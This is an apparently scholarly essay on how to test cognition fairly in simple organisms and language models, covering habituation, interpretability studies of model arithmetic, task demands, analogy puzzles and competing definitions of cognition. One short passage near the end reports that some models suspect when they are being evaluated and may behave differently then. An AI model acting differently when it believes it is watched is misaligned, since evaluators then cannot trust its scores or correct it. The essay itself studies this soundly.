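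Gelber's *Paramecium* also did better with spaced training. But if ordinary chemical breakdown can produce a spacing effect, finding one in a cell is weak evidence that the cell learns as animals do.

The model of slime mold habituation by Nishi and colleagues also combines a quick response with a slow trace. With their fitted values, once the quinine is gone, a disturbance to the pressure difference that drives the slime mold forward halves in about 1.3 hours, while a rise shared by the front and rear pressures takes about 31 hours to halve. The next day, the simulated slime mold therefore moves at normal speed on plain agar but slows less on quinine than it did before. Real slime molds showed this pattern too, since earlier crossings of quinine did not affect how quickly they crossed plain agar.

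### A cheap ability or a weak test

If a few proteins can produce a decrease in response that isn't fatigue or dulled senses, one reading is that habituation requires very little. Calculators made arithmetic easy to do, and nobody concluded that they weren't really doing arithmetic. Pla-Mauri and Solé lean toward this reading, depending on the definition of cognition. They expect cognition to be widespread among single cells if it means changing responses according to past stimulation, but rare there if it requires neural representations. They also point out that a circuit can be easy to design but hard for a cell to sustain. The repressor has to last from one stimulus to the next, while cell division keeps diluting it, and *E. coli* can divide about every two hours.

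Alternatively, the test may be too weak. The habituation circuit has only one input, so nobody could check whether a different stimulus still gets a strong response or restores the response to the original one. Nishi and colleagues set out to reproduce only two of the ten hallmarks of habituation, the decrease in response and the recovery after rest. If simple systems can show those two, experimenters should test for more of the ten before calling a change habituation.

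Both readings can be correct, because people use the same test for different purposes. A decrease followed by recovery is weak evidence of habituation. If a circuit showed all ten hallmarks, it would be hard to deny that it habituates, and fair to say that a simple mechanism can produce habituation. But habituation would then also be poor evidence of anything more demanding, such as representation. It is a mistake to treat habituation as a sign of cognition in a slime mold and then dismiss it as mere chemistry in an engineered bacterium. Requiring the subject to be alive would exclude the oil drop, but it can't separate these two cases, because the bacterium is alive too.

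### Networks that add on a circle

Critics of claims about AI cognition object more often that the mechanism is unlike ours than that it is simple. Mechanistic chauvinism is denying that a success is genuine because the process behind it differs from the human one. Millière and Rathkopf describe the mistake as assuming that a strategy lacks generality merely because it differs from ours. A model could add by an unfamiliar method and still add better than people do.

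The classic examples come from small networks that researchers trained in 2022 and 2023 on addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that their network had developed a general method. It represented numbers as positions on circles and combined them with trigonometric identities such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

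Hardly anyone adds this way, but the method worked on pairs that were not in the training data. For part of training, the network also contained memorized answers that interfered with the general method and lowered the network's test score, so it had a general way of adding before its test results showed it.

*Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) shows how a true lookup table performs on the same kind of task. The numbers wrap around at 113, so there are 12,769 possible pairs. The table stores the answers to 3,830 of them and does no better than chance, about 0.9%, on the other 8,939.

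The paper then applied a kind of filter that researchers use to reveal a rule inside a network. The filter averages a system's outputs over all pairs with the same sum. With the filter, the table scored 100% on the pairs it had never stored, because each was averaged with stored pairs that had the same answer. But the researchers had to know the correct sums to group the pairs, so the filter had done the addition for the table. Someone who tried the filter only on a trained network could easily have credited the network with a rule that the filter supplied.

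### Arithmetic inside language models

Researchers have since looked for similar methods in language models, which learn arithmetic as a small part of learning from text. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three models represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched into a spiral, and add them with a version of the clock method.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model estimated the size of the answer along one path and worked out the last digit along another, then combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That explanation probably reflects how people explain sums in the training text, so it is poor evidence of how the model adds. The researchers caution that their technique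 captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short prompts.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model treated August as 8, added 6 to get 14, and then converted 14 to February. It did not move six places around a circle, even though it represents the months in one. The researchers traced the addition to 28 artificial neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. The model also used these neurons for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums.

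They checked this by copying part of the model's internal activity from a question about months into an ordinary addition problem. In more than 60% of cases, the model gave the sum from the month question, such as 14, or that sum plus 100. It never answered with a month. This is good evidence against the model using a separate table for each kind of question, because a table of months would contain month names, not the number 14.

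Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, studied Gemma4-12B, a newer model that can also read sums from images. They found the part of its activity that controlled its answers to typed sums, then tried to use that part to change its answers to sums in pictures. When the operation was the same, this had on average only 53% of the effect of using the part found for pictures. Rotating and rescaling the activity first raised this to 91%. The model therefore arranges numbers in the same way for both formats, but at a different scale and orientation.

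The most clock-like features accounted for 84% of the effect in Llama-3.1-8B but only 23% in Gemma4-12B, so language models differ from one another as well as from people. People also differ, since one person might add 36 and 59 by carrying and another by adding 60 and subtracting one. Anyone who requires a model to use the human method would have to say which one.

### Using a mechanism to predict failures

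Critics of AI have a stronger argument than the objection that its mechanism is unlike ours. Two systems that succeed in different ways will probably fail in different situations, so a model's success on a test written for people is a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere. The standard example is image-recognition programs that relied on texture and failed on images altered in ways people couldn't see.

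Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, tested Qwen3-4B on 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. When people add on paper, a carry is always a whole number. The researchers argue that the model instead estimates a continuous quantity, with some random error, and rounds it down to get the carry. If so, it should make most of its mistakes when that quantity is close to a whole number.

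In a shorter sum, 150 + 250 + 150, the last two digits of the numbers add up to 150, so the quantity for the hundreds column is 1.50 and the carry is 1. A small error in estimating that quantity would not change the carry. In 199 + 299 + 101, the last two digits add up to 199, so the quantity is 1.99. The carry is still 1, but a slight overestimate would turn it into 2, and the model would answer 699 instead of 599. The model's errors fitted this pattern, whereas a person who forgets to carry would have no special trouble with sums like the second.

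The mechanism can also show that a failure is narrower than it looks. Llama-3.1-8B answered 82% of questions about months correctly when the interval was a year or less, and most of its mistakes came when the answer passed December. When Feucht and colleagues copied the model's activity from questions it had got wrong into ordinary addition problems, the correct sum appeared 63% of the time, so the model had often done the addition correctly and failed at a later step. Asked for the month twenty months after October, for example, it had reached 30 but failed to convert 30 into June.

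Without such evidence, a failure outside the original test is hard to interpret. Keller and Eisenmann describe a puzzle about someone who finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. In 2023, Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5, an early model, still predicted the mistaken belief. He concluded that such models probably can't track what other people believe. Later researchers found that many of these errors disappeared when the puzzle said that the person could see the popcorn. The model may have lacked knowledge about transparent bags rather than the ability to track beliefs.

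The critics are therefore right that an unfamiliar mechanism is a reason to test further, but its unfamiliarity doesn't determine the results. A failure counts against the claim only if the claimed ability should have covered the case tested.

### Reading a carry and changing it

Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained simple programs called probes, which successfully read carries from the internal activity of Olmo-3-7B. Dalton then tried to change the carries, using pairs of problems in which a different carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. One method produced the predicted answer for 12.5% of 64 pairs in the fully trained model and 1.6% in an earlier version. Another method never worked.

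The carry that the probes found might be a by-product of the calculation, just as a warm kitchen wall can show that the oven is on, even though warming the wall won't bake the bread. Or the model might use the carry, and the methods changed the wrong part of the activity. Dalton says that his results can't distinguish these explanations. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small network trained only on multiplication develops an explicit carry when the problems are in a suitable format. It suggests that large language models may not have one because their training data never required it.

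Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can find a feature they recognize inside a network even when it contributes little to what the network does. Someone who expects a model to add as people do may find a carry and stop looking. A better check is to use the proposed mechanism to predict the model's answers, including its mistakes, on problems that researchers didn't use to develop their account. For example, if Qwen3-4B rounds an estimate to get its carries, it should make more mistakes on new sums when the value it estimates is 1.99 than when it is 1.50.

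## Giving a language model a fair test

When Llama-3.1-8B named the wrong month, it had often done the addition correctly and gone wrong afterward. An evaluator who saw only its answers might have concluded that it couldn't add. This mistake, treating every failure on a test as lack of the capacity tested, is called auxiliary oversight. Millière and Rathkopf describe three other causes of failure in language models. They complain that researchers allow for such causes when testing people but rarely when testing models.

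### Three ways to fail despite having the ability

An extra task demand is anything a test requires besides the ability it is supposed to measure. Babies of six to nine months look toward an object when someone names it, though they can't yet say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024) use this example in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* and distinguish extra demands from ordinary difficulty. Larger numbers make an arithmetic test harder, but it still tests arithmetic. Turning the sums into word problems adds an extra demand, because a child who adds well might misread the story.

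The second is a limit on computation at the time of the test. Most language models do a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text they produce, so a model that must answer immediately can do little calculation first. If it can write out intermediate steps, it can do more calculation and use each result in the next step, much as a student can solve a problem on paper that she couldn't solve in her head.

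Millière and Rathkopf also describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculation before producing a word. In one test sentence, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars had to buy larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favored "jars" as the missing word, and after more it favored the correct answer, "glow sticks". Only the number of repetitions had changed, so the first answer was poor evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem.

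The third is interference between processes inside the model. A bilingual child may do badly on a vocabulary test in one language because words from the other keep coming to mind. Similarly, the small network that learned to add on a circle scored poorly for a while because memorized answers interfered.

### Letters and digits that the model doesn't receive

Tokenization places an extra demand on a language model in almost every test. Before the model receives the text, a separate program splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a number. Developers build the list of tokens by finding which characters often occur together, so a common word usually gets its own token and a rare word is split into several.

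"Strawberry", for example, might become *str*, *aw* and *berry*. The model receives a number for each of these tokens, and the numbers don't show which letters the tokens contain. To count the r's, it must have learned each token's spelling from other text. An evaluator can check whether spelling is the obstacle by writing the word as s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y. If the model now counts three r's, its earlier mistake was probably about spelling, but if it still gets two, it probably has trouble counting.

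Tokens can also misalign the digits in a sum. Suppose the program splits long numbers into groups of three:

| Number | Split from the left | Split from the right |
|---|---|---|
| 1234567 | 123, 456, 7 | 1, 234, 567 |
| 89123 | 891, 23 | 89, 123 |

When the program splits from the right, the last groups both contain hundreds, tens and ones, so the model can start by adding 567 and 123. When it splits from the left, the last groups are 7 and 23, and the model has to match the 7 with the 3. Such misalignment helps explain why models' arithmetic improved so much when experimenters reduced the effect of tokens in the work that Voudouris and colleagues cite.

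Checking a model's tokens serves the same purpose as remeasuring printed cards to allow for a bee's eyesight. But whether a failure is auxiliary, meaning that it comes from something other than the ability being tested, depends on the claim. A model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry" may still be able to count, but the mistake does show that it is unreliable for proofreading crossword answers.

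### Asking about grammar or comparing probabilities

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways to test whether a model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. One is to show the model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better. The other is to compare the probabilities it assigns to the two sentences, without asking it anything.

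A model that predicts text one word at a time gives a sentence the probability

P(word 1) × P(word 2, given word 1) × P(word 3, given words 1 and 2) × …

"Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" begin with the same two words, so those words cancel out when we compare the sentences' probabilities. Suppose the model gives "has" a 2% chance of coming next and "have" a 0.1% chance, and then gives "studied" the same chance after either. The grammatical sentence is 20 times as probable, so the model has distinguished the two. To answer the question "Which is better?", the model must also interpret the question, compare the sentences and report the result as "1" or "2".

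Hu and Levy tested three versions of Google's Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series. They measured word prediction, plausibility judgments and grammar. Comparing the probabilities the models assigned nearly always gave the best scores. The less a question resembled predicting the next word, the less the models' answers agreed with those probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a question about grammar doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

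Hu and Frank then tested 13 models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The advantage of comparing probabilities was smaller in larger models, which Hu and Frank had predicted because extra demands affect younger children most. For grammar, this trend was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), and two of the five model families stayed near chance at every size when asked directly.

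Comparing probabilities has a weakness too. "Child has" is more common in English than "child have", so a program that tracked only which words often appear next to each other would also give the correct sentence a higher probability. Another of Hu and Levy's examples is harder to pass that way. After "The keys to the cabinet", the correct verb is "are", but the nearest noun is singular. A program that relied on neighboring words would give "is" a higher probability, so this example works as a cue-conflict test.

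The linguist Roni Katzir objected that the distinction between performance and competence doesn't apply to language models. As Hu and Levy report his argument, a person who misreads a sentence can recover with more time, but more time doesn't help a model, so its failures show a lack of competence. That premise is wrong for many later models, which do better when they can write out more steps. Katzir's conclusion would still be right about some claims. If someone claims that a model can explain grammar, asking it about grammar is the right test.

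These models date from 2024 or earlier. If the trend with size continued, testing today's much larger models by asking them questions should put them at little disadvantage. Outsiders often can't check this because they can't get the word probabilities they need for comparison. OpenAI, for example, stopped providing probabilities for arbitrary words from one of its models two days before a conference accepted Hu and Levy's paper.

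### Nested sentences and untrained models

In the sentence "The dogs that the boy who the teachers like walks are friendly," each verb has to agree with a different noun, and "dogs" is nine words away from "are". In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people handled agreement in such nested sentences better than language models did.

Millière and Rathkopf recount that Andrew Lampinen noticed the researchers had given the people instructions, training and feedback, but had given the models no introduction to the task. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than those the people had seen.

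This is strong evidence against the original comparison, but it leaves open whether the examples showed the models what the task was or taught them the pattern. People's training could also have done either, so the new comparison is fairer in any case. An experimenter could test whether a model could already handle nesting by giving it examples with no nested clauses. If those helped as much as nested ones, the model had probably needed only an explanation of the task.

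The experimenter could also make the conditions equal by giving people the bare sentences with no training. If people then did much worse, training would account for a good part of their original lead.

### The dispute over a scrambled alphabet

In a letter-string analogy, someone sees that a b c d changes to a b c e and has to change i j k l in the same way. Most people answer i j k m. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 outperformed the average undergraduate on most types of these puzzles. Critics suspected that GPT-3 had learned from similar puzzles in its training text.

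Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, therefore put the alphabet in a random order and included that order in the prompt. GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every type of puzzle. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended the test to more alphabets, including some made of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, people averaged 75% across all the alphabets and GPT-4 averaged 45%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' scores fell with the unfamiliar ones.

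Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the obstacle was counting. Hodel and West's alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n. Suppose b f z t changes to b f z n, and the model must change p d i c in the same way. The letters b f z t are 6 7 8 9 in that alphabet, and the change replaces 9 with 10. The letters p d i c are 21 22 23 24, so the answer is 21 22 23 25, or p d i s. In their view, a model that loses track of positions will fail however well it reasons by analogy.

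To test this, Webb and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. It used the code to look up positions and did about as well as people. It scored 22.5% when told not to use code, close to ordinary GPT-4's 21.7%, so the improvement came from the code. Webb and colleagues also got nearly the same results with a new alphabet, which makes it unlikely that the model had memorized published answers. On one type of puzzle, the version with code succeeded once in ten tries, and that was the only time it used code to measure the gap between letters.

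Lewis and Mitchell answered that the puzzles don't require counting. A solver only needs to know which letter comes next, and GPT-4 could name the next letter every time. But when Webb and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of letters up to two places apart, it identified the distance only 10.8% of the time.

The two results are compatible because they concern different steps. A solver first has to recognize that n comes after t, and then find the letter that comes after c. Lewis and Mitchell tested the second step, and Webb and colleagues tested the first. But recognizing how two things are related is a large part of analogy, so a model that fails at the first step might be failing at analogy. The code may also have done more than count, since it turned a strange puzzle into a familiar pattern of numbers. Webb and colleagues reply that people also recast unfamiliar problems in familiar terms, and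 that GPT-4 wrote the code without being told to.

Counting can't explain another of Lewis and Mitchell's results. They gave GPT-4 grids of digits with one missing, as in some intelligence tests. It scored 81% when the blank was always in the bottom right corner and 48% when it could be anywhere. People scored 72% and 77%, respectively. GPT-4 could tell where the answer belonged, because in a separate check it had located the blank in all nine positions. Perhaps the bottom right corner was easier because filling it meant continuing the text, but someone would have to test that before using it to excuse the lower score.

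Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, included children aged seven to nine. Everyone solved the same five kinds of puzzle in each alphabet:

| Average score | Ordinary alphabet | Greek letters | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
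| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

The children did no better than most of the models with ordinary letters, but their scores didn't drop when the letters changed. Claude 3.5's scores did drop, although it could name neighboring letters and symbols about equally well in all three alphabets, so a lack of that knowledge doesn't explain its failures. But the models could produce only ten tokens per answer, which left almost no room to work through a problem. Stevenson and colleagues had tried to match the instructions for children and models, but this limit left the second of Millière and Rathkopf's obstacles in place.

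### What newer models do

All of these analogy results come from models released by 2024. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested two small open models on letter strings in the ordinary alphabet. After two examples, both models could usually replace a letter with the next one, but they found it harder to replace a letter with the previous one. On the previous-letter puzzles, the Gemma model got the changed letter right 23.6% of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter. A scrambled alphabet or a misunderstanding of the format can't explain that pattern.

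The leading models of late 2026 are far larger, write out long reasoning before they answer and can run code. GPT-4 with code had already matched people on the scrambled alphabet, so they are unlikely to have much difficulty with that puzzle. But more computation doesn't fix every failure. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3-mini a harder version of a pattern test in *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?*, with longer patterns, a wider range of values and simulated uncertainty about what the shapes were. Its score fell from 86.6% to 17.0%, close to chance, although it produced 3.4 times as much reasoning.

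*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found large drops in accuracy among more recent models when questions looked like riddles but contained no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 98.8% in a comparison condition to 30.1%, and GPT-5.4 fell from 91.1% to 43.5%. Most of the models, though not Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept giving inventive answers when a plain one was correct.

The study was testing flexible reasoning, which includes noticing that a question has no trick. The models' failure therefore still counts against them, even though a habit learned from riddles explains it and someone could say that the habit interfered with a sound ability to reason.

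### Showing that a demand is auxiliary

If a defender can always blame a failure on an auxiliary task demand, no result can count against the claim that a model has an ability. Millière and Rathkopf limit this defense by requiring that the demand actually lower performance and that it be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Experiments can settle whether the first condition is met, but the second depends partly on how we define the ability, as the disagreement over analogy shows. An evaluator should therefore fix that definition before seeing any scores.

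The evaluator should then test the demand alone. If counting is supposed to be the obstacle, the model should count badly even when no analogy is involved. Removing the demand should also raise the score without supplying the ability being tested. Help can easily supply that ability, as the averaging filter did when it made a lookup table seem to add. To check for this, the evaluator can give the same help to a system known to lack the ability. If that system's score rises just as much, the help is probably solving the problem.

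The failures should also follow the demand from one puzzle to the next. For the scrambled alphabet, the two explanations predict different results:

| Change to the puzzle | If counting is the obstacle | If the model can't use analogies in unfamiliar alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| List each letter with the one after it, such as "t, then n" | Score rises | Score stays low |
| Use a rule that ignores order, such as repeating a letter | Score stays high | Score falls |
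| Increase the distance between related letters | Score falls steadily | No steady change |

The first change would be a better test than code, because it removes the counting without turning letters into numbers. On the second, Stevenson and colleagues have already found that all four of their models could apply repetition rules to Greek letters and symbols, which suggests that the difficulty was using an unfamiliar order. The result doesn't show that counting was the difficulty, and repeating a letter may just be an easier analogy.

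Evidence from inside the model can be more direct. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether a failure arises in the parts that produce the model's successes or somewhere else. The mistakes about months arose somewhere else, because the model often did the addition correctly. When nobody has evidence of either kind, a failure should lower our confidence that the model has the ability, even if we can imagine another explanation.

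### Subjects that have read about the tests

Even under fair conditions, language models differ in two ways from the organisms in earlier experiments. First, a model trained on human writing can reproduce the signs of a capacity without having it, especially since that writing includes many published tests. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem. They raised it about signs of feeling, but it also applies to signs of cognition.

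The problem is more serious for some tests than for others. If a model correctly adds numbers that appear nowhere in its training text, it doesn't matter that people have written about addition, because getting new sums right is the ability in question. A model's description of its own reasoning is weaker evidence. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, described carrying the one when it had added in another way. Webb and colleagues cite GPT-4's accurate explanations in support of their view. Those are more convincing than Haiku's because readers can compare them with the code GPT-4 ran, but they don't show how GPT-4 decided which code to write.

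New test items help with this problem, and scrambled alphabets were an attempt to provide them. New items don't help with the second difference, which is that a model may recognize that it is being tested. Some models have written during evaluations that they suspected this. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, its score may not predict its behavior in ordinary use. An evaluator could check for this by giving the model the same task twice, once labeled as a test and once as part of a routine job.

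## Judging AI systems against each definition

A fair test can show a language model's abilities, but whether those abilities make it cognitive depends on the definition of cognition. It also depends on which system someone is judging, because the same model can answer a single question, work for hours as an agent, or control a robot.

### One model in three arrangements

The simplest setup is a language model answering one prompt. Its weights stay fixed, so it can draw only on what it learned in training and the text of the prompt.

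In an agent, software around the model runs some of the model's output as commands and adds the results to the next prompt. This lets the agent search files, run code and save notes for later. Such tools can greatly improve performance. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) cites GeneGPT, which let an OpenAI model query genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a benchmark where models without tools scored between 0 and 0.44.

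In the last arrangement, the model controls a real or simulated body. Camera images go in and movement commands come out.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that there is little evidence so far on how memory, tools and action affect the cognitive status of these models. The table applies each published definition to systems that its authors did not judge.

| Definition | Model answering one prompt | Agent with tools and memory | Model controlling a body |
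|---|---|---|---|
| Biogenic (Lyon) | Excluded: it has no needs for its answer to serve. | Excluded: its notes serve the user's task, not its own survival. | Excluded: the body does not grow, feed or repair itself. |
| Sensorimotor (van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken) | Excluded: it never senses the effects of its answer. | Excluded: it responds to the results of its actions, but has no metabolism. | Excluded: it may coordinate sensing and movement, but has no metabolism. |
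| Representational (Adams) | Contested: internal states guide its answers, but their content may depend on people. | Contested: its notes get their meaning from people, so the case rests on the model inside. | Contested: a camera links its states to objects, but they must also be able to be false. |
| Rosciglione's thresholds | Excluded: it is not an organism, and it keeps nothing from the exchange. | Excluded: it is not an organism, though it chooses among tools and uses stored results. | Excluded: it is not an organism, though it can adapt its movements to a new room. |
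| Šekrst's criteria | Excluded: it does nothing to maintain the conditions it needs to exist. | Excluded: it uses feedback and memory, but not to keep itself going. | Excluded: it may keep its balance, but its existence does not depend on doing so. |

These systems have very different abilities but receive the same verdicts in the table. Most of the exclusions come from requiring a system to be alive, or at least to maintain itself. Without that requirement, the agent and the robot would have a reasonable case under several definitions, but the model answering one prompt would still have a weak case under most of them.

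### Whether cognition requires life

The case for the requirement rests on the view that cognition must serve the system that has it. A bacterium that stops finding food starves, so swimming away from sugar is a mistake for the bacterium itself, whatever an observer thinks. When a language model gives a wrong answer, the user may be harmed, but the model carries on as before. *Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) points out that people can copy, pause or reset an artificial system without any loss to it, and that its goals come from outside. Someone who holds this view would conclude that the model has no cognition.

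*De-anthropomorphizing the mind* takes this position. It traces meaning and standards of success to the conditions an organism needs to stay alive, and reserves "cognition proper" for living systems. Some nonliving materials, such as alloys that return to an earlier shape, also store traces of what has happened to them. The paper credits these only with "proto-cognition", because they do not maintain themselves.

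Critics can reply that this settles the question by stipulation. If only living things can have cognition, nothing an AI system did in a test could count as evidence of it, just as nothing a pea did could count if cognition required neurons. That objection works against a definition given without a reason, but the argument about stakes offers the reason that a system with nothing to lose has no standard of its own by which it could be right or wrong.

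A critic could answer that training supplies a standard. Developers adjusted the model's weights until certain errors became rare, much as natural selection left the bacterium with a tendency to swim toward sugar, and neither system chose its standard. But the bacterium's standard still applies to it, because it will die if it fails to find food. A finished model can go on making errors indefinitely with no effect on itself.

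That is a real difference, but it is unclear why it should matter to abilities such as remembering, comparing or planning. Someone solving a crossword is thinking, even though she has almost nothing at stake. She is alive, so she isn't a counterexample to the claim that cognition requires life, but she does show that thinking need not serve survival. Anyone who makes that claim then has to explain why solving the crossword counts as cognition in her and not in a machine.

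Šekrst draws on both cybernetics, which studies self-regulation in living and artificial systems alike, and enactivist work that restricts cognition to organisms. Ashby, the cyberneticist behind her requirement of maintaining internal conditions, held that an adaptive system need not be alive. He built the homeostat, a machine that rearranged its own connections at random whenever it left a set range, until it was stable again. It doesn't meet her requirement, because it would have gone on existing even if it had failed to regulate itself. A robot that finds its charger before its battery runs out comes closer, but if the battery does run out, its owner can recharge it a week later, whereas nobody can revive a starved bacterium.

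Michael Levin, who co-wrote *Cognition spaces*, expects the same capacities to arise in many materials. The paper defines cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information, and notes that even small networks of molecules outside a cell can have some form of memory. Levin and his colleagues treat the extent of cognition as a question for experiment. They would try the methods of behavioral science on unfamiliar systems and keep using them wherever they prove useful.

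One such experiment used language models. The human brain uses largely separate networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other people and reasoning about physical objects. This might be a way of saving energy, since neural activity uses a lot of energy and specialization lets most neurons stay quiet. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for the same division in six language models. Training does not penalize these models for using more artificial neurons.

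They gave the models 46 tasks of these four kinds and identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each task. They then replaced those neurons' activity with activity from a different version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind and 2.5% on tasks of other kinds, so the specialization doesn't depend on a living system's need to save energy.

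This supports Levin's position for one feature of brains. It doesn't make the models cognitive, because none of the definitions in the table requires a system to be organized like a human brain, and adding that requirement would bring back the human standard. Experiments of this kind can show that a particular capacity doesn't require life, but they can't refute the argument about stakes, because someone who accepts it could agree that an AI system has every capacity on the list and still deny that any of them amounts to cognition.

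### Mapping living and artificial systems together

Solé and colleagues hope to avoid arguing over definitions by comparing systems in three diagrams, each with three axes:

| Diagram | Axes | Some of the systems in it |
|---|---|---|
| Basal | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity | Bacteria, slime molds, miniature organs grown in laboratories |
| Neural | Agency, interaction among agents, computational complexity | Insect colonies, humans, robots |
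| Human and AI together | Complexity of the AI, human control, depth of exchange | Early chatbots, companion robots, language models |

In the neural diagram, artificial systems cluster at high computational complexity and low agency. The paper defines agency as how much a system's choices matter to its own continued existence. Let *V* measure how far the system is from breaking down, and let π be its policy, meaning its way of choosing actions. The expected total of *V* over a period of length *T* is

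*J*(π) = E[∫₀ᵀ *V* d*t*],

and agency is the size of the change in *J* when the policy changes, |∂*J*/∂π|.

Suppose we score a bacterium's condition, *V*, from 0 (starved) to 10 (well fed), and add up the hourly scores to get *J*. Over ten hours, swimming toward sugar keeps *V* at an average of 8, so *J* is 80. Swimming at random keeps *V* at an average of 3, so *J* is 30. The bacterium's policy therefore makes a difference of 50. A language model's weights stay intact on the company's computers whatever it answers, so *V* stays at 10 and *J* is always 100. The difference is zero, so the model has no agency under this definition.

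The result depends on the period and on what counts as the system. Over two years, a model that answers badly may lose its users, and the company may retire it, so its answers do affect how long it stays in use. But the company might keep the weights on a disk, and the retired model would still exist. The formula also gives some agency to a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock before the battery dies, although the paper describes the Roomba as an instrument of human agency. This is sensible for a measure of self-maintenance, but it means a vacuum cleaner can score higher than the best language model. Low agency therefore doesn't indicate low cognitive ability, and the paper doesn't treat it that way, since agency is only one of its several axes.

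Solé and colleagues say the diagrams show only relative positions, not measured distances. They read the empty regions as evidence of evolutionary history, physical limits or designs that nobody has tried. But an empty region could also reflect which examples the researchers chose and where they placed them. One axis of the third diagram also isn't entirely clear, because it is human control in the text but human cognitive complexity in the caption.

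The axes also leave out most of what researchers tried to find out in experiments on bees, plants and slime molds, including which kind of learning a system shows, which cue it uses and how reliably it succeeds. A slime mold that had habituated to salt and one that had only absorbed it could appear at the same point. The slime mold and the language model also appear in diagrams with different axes, so a reader can't use the diagrams to compare them directly.

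*De-anthropomorphizing the mind* places living things on a single spectrum, from bacteria to humans, according to the complexity of their cognition, intelligence and awareness. The spectrum has no place for a nonliving system that solves hard problems. A language model and a shape-memory alloy both fall outside cognition proper, and the framework offers little way to describe the large difference between them.

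The framework makes a testable prediction. If cognition depends on how a whole organism is organized, then disrupting communication among its cells should impair its adaptive behavior, even when the signaling within each cell still works. The paper's main example is the planarian flatworm, which can regrow its whole body from a small piece and seems to rely on long-range electrical signals to do so. But cutting a car's fuel line also stops the car, even though the engine still works. If the prediction succeeds, it will show that the behavior depends on organization, but not that the behavior is cognition or that nonliving systems can't have cognition.

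### Whether language models use representations

Adams's definition doesn't mention life, so an AI system could meet it without maintaining itself. Yetman (2025) argues in *Representation in large language models* that language models sometimes work by processing representations and not just by looking up memorized answers. Yetman gives four conditions that together are enough for an internal state to represent something.

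The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a network built like a language model but trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without being given the rules or shown a board. A player may place a disc only where it traps at least one of the opponent's discs, so whether a move is legal depends on who holds which squares.

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence from Othello-GPT |
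|---|---|---|
| Information | The state reduces uncertainty about some feature. | A probe can read from the network's activity who holds each square. |
| Exploitability | The system is able to use that information. | Even a very simple probe can read it, so later parts of the network probably can too. |
| Behavior | Using it makes behavior reliable when conditions change. | After training that left out a quarter of the tree of possible games, 99.98% of its moves were still legal. |
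| Role | The state helps cause the behavior. | When researchers changed the recorded holder of a square, the predicted moves changed to suit. |

The first condition has a standard mathematical form. The information that a state *R* carries about a feature *z* is

*I*(*R*, *z*) = *H*(*z*) − *H*(*z* | *R*),

where *H*(*z*) is the uncertainty about the feature and *H*(*z* | *R*) is the uncertainty that remains once the state is known. If a square is equally likely to belong to either player, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If the network's activity indicates the right player 90% of the time, about 0.47 bits remain, so the activity carries 0.53 bits. This condition is easy to meet. The wear on a staircase carries information about how many people have climbed it, but the building doesn't use that information for anything, so the wear fails the other conditions.

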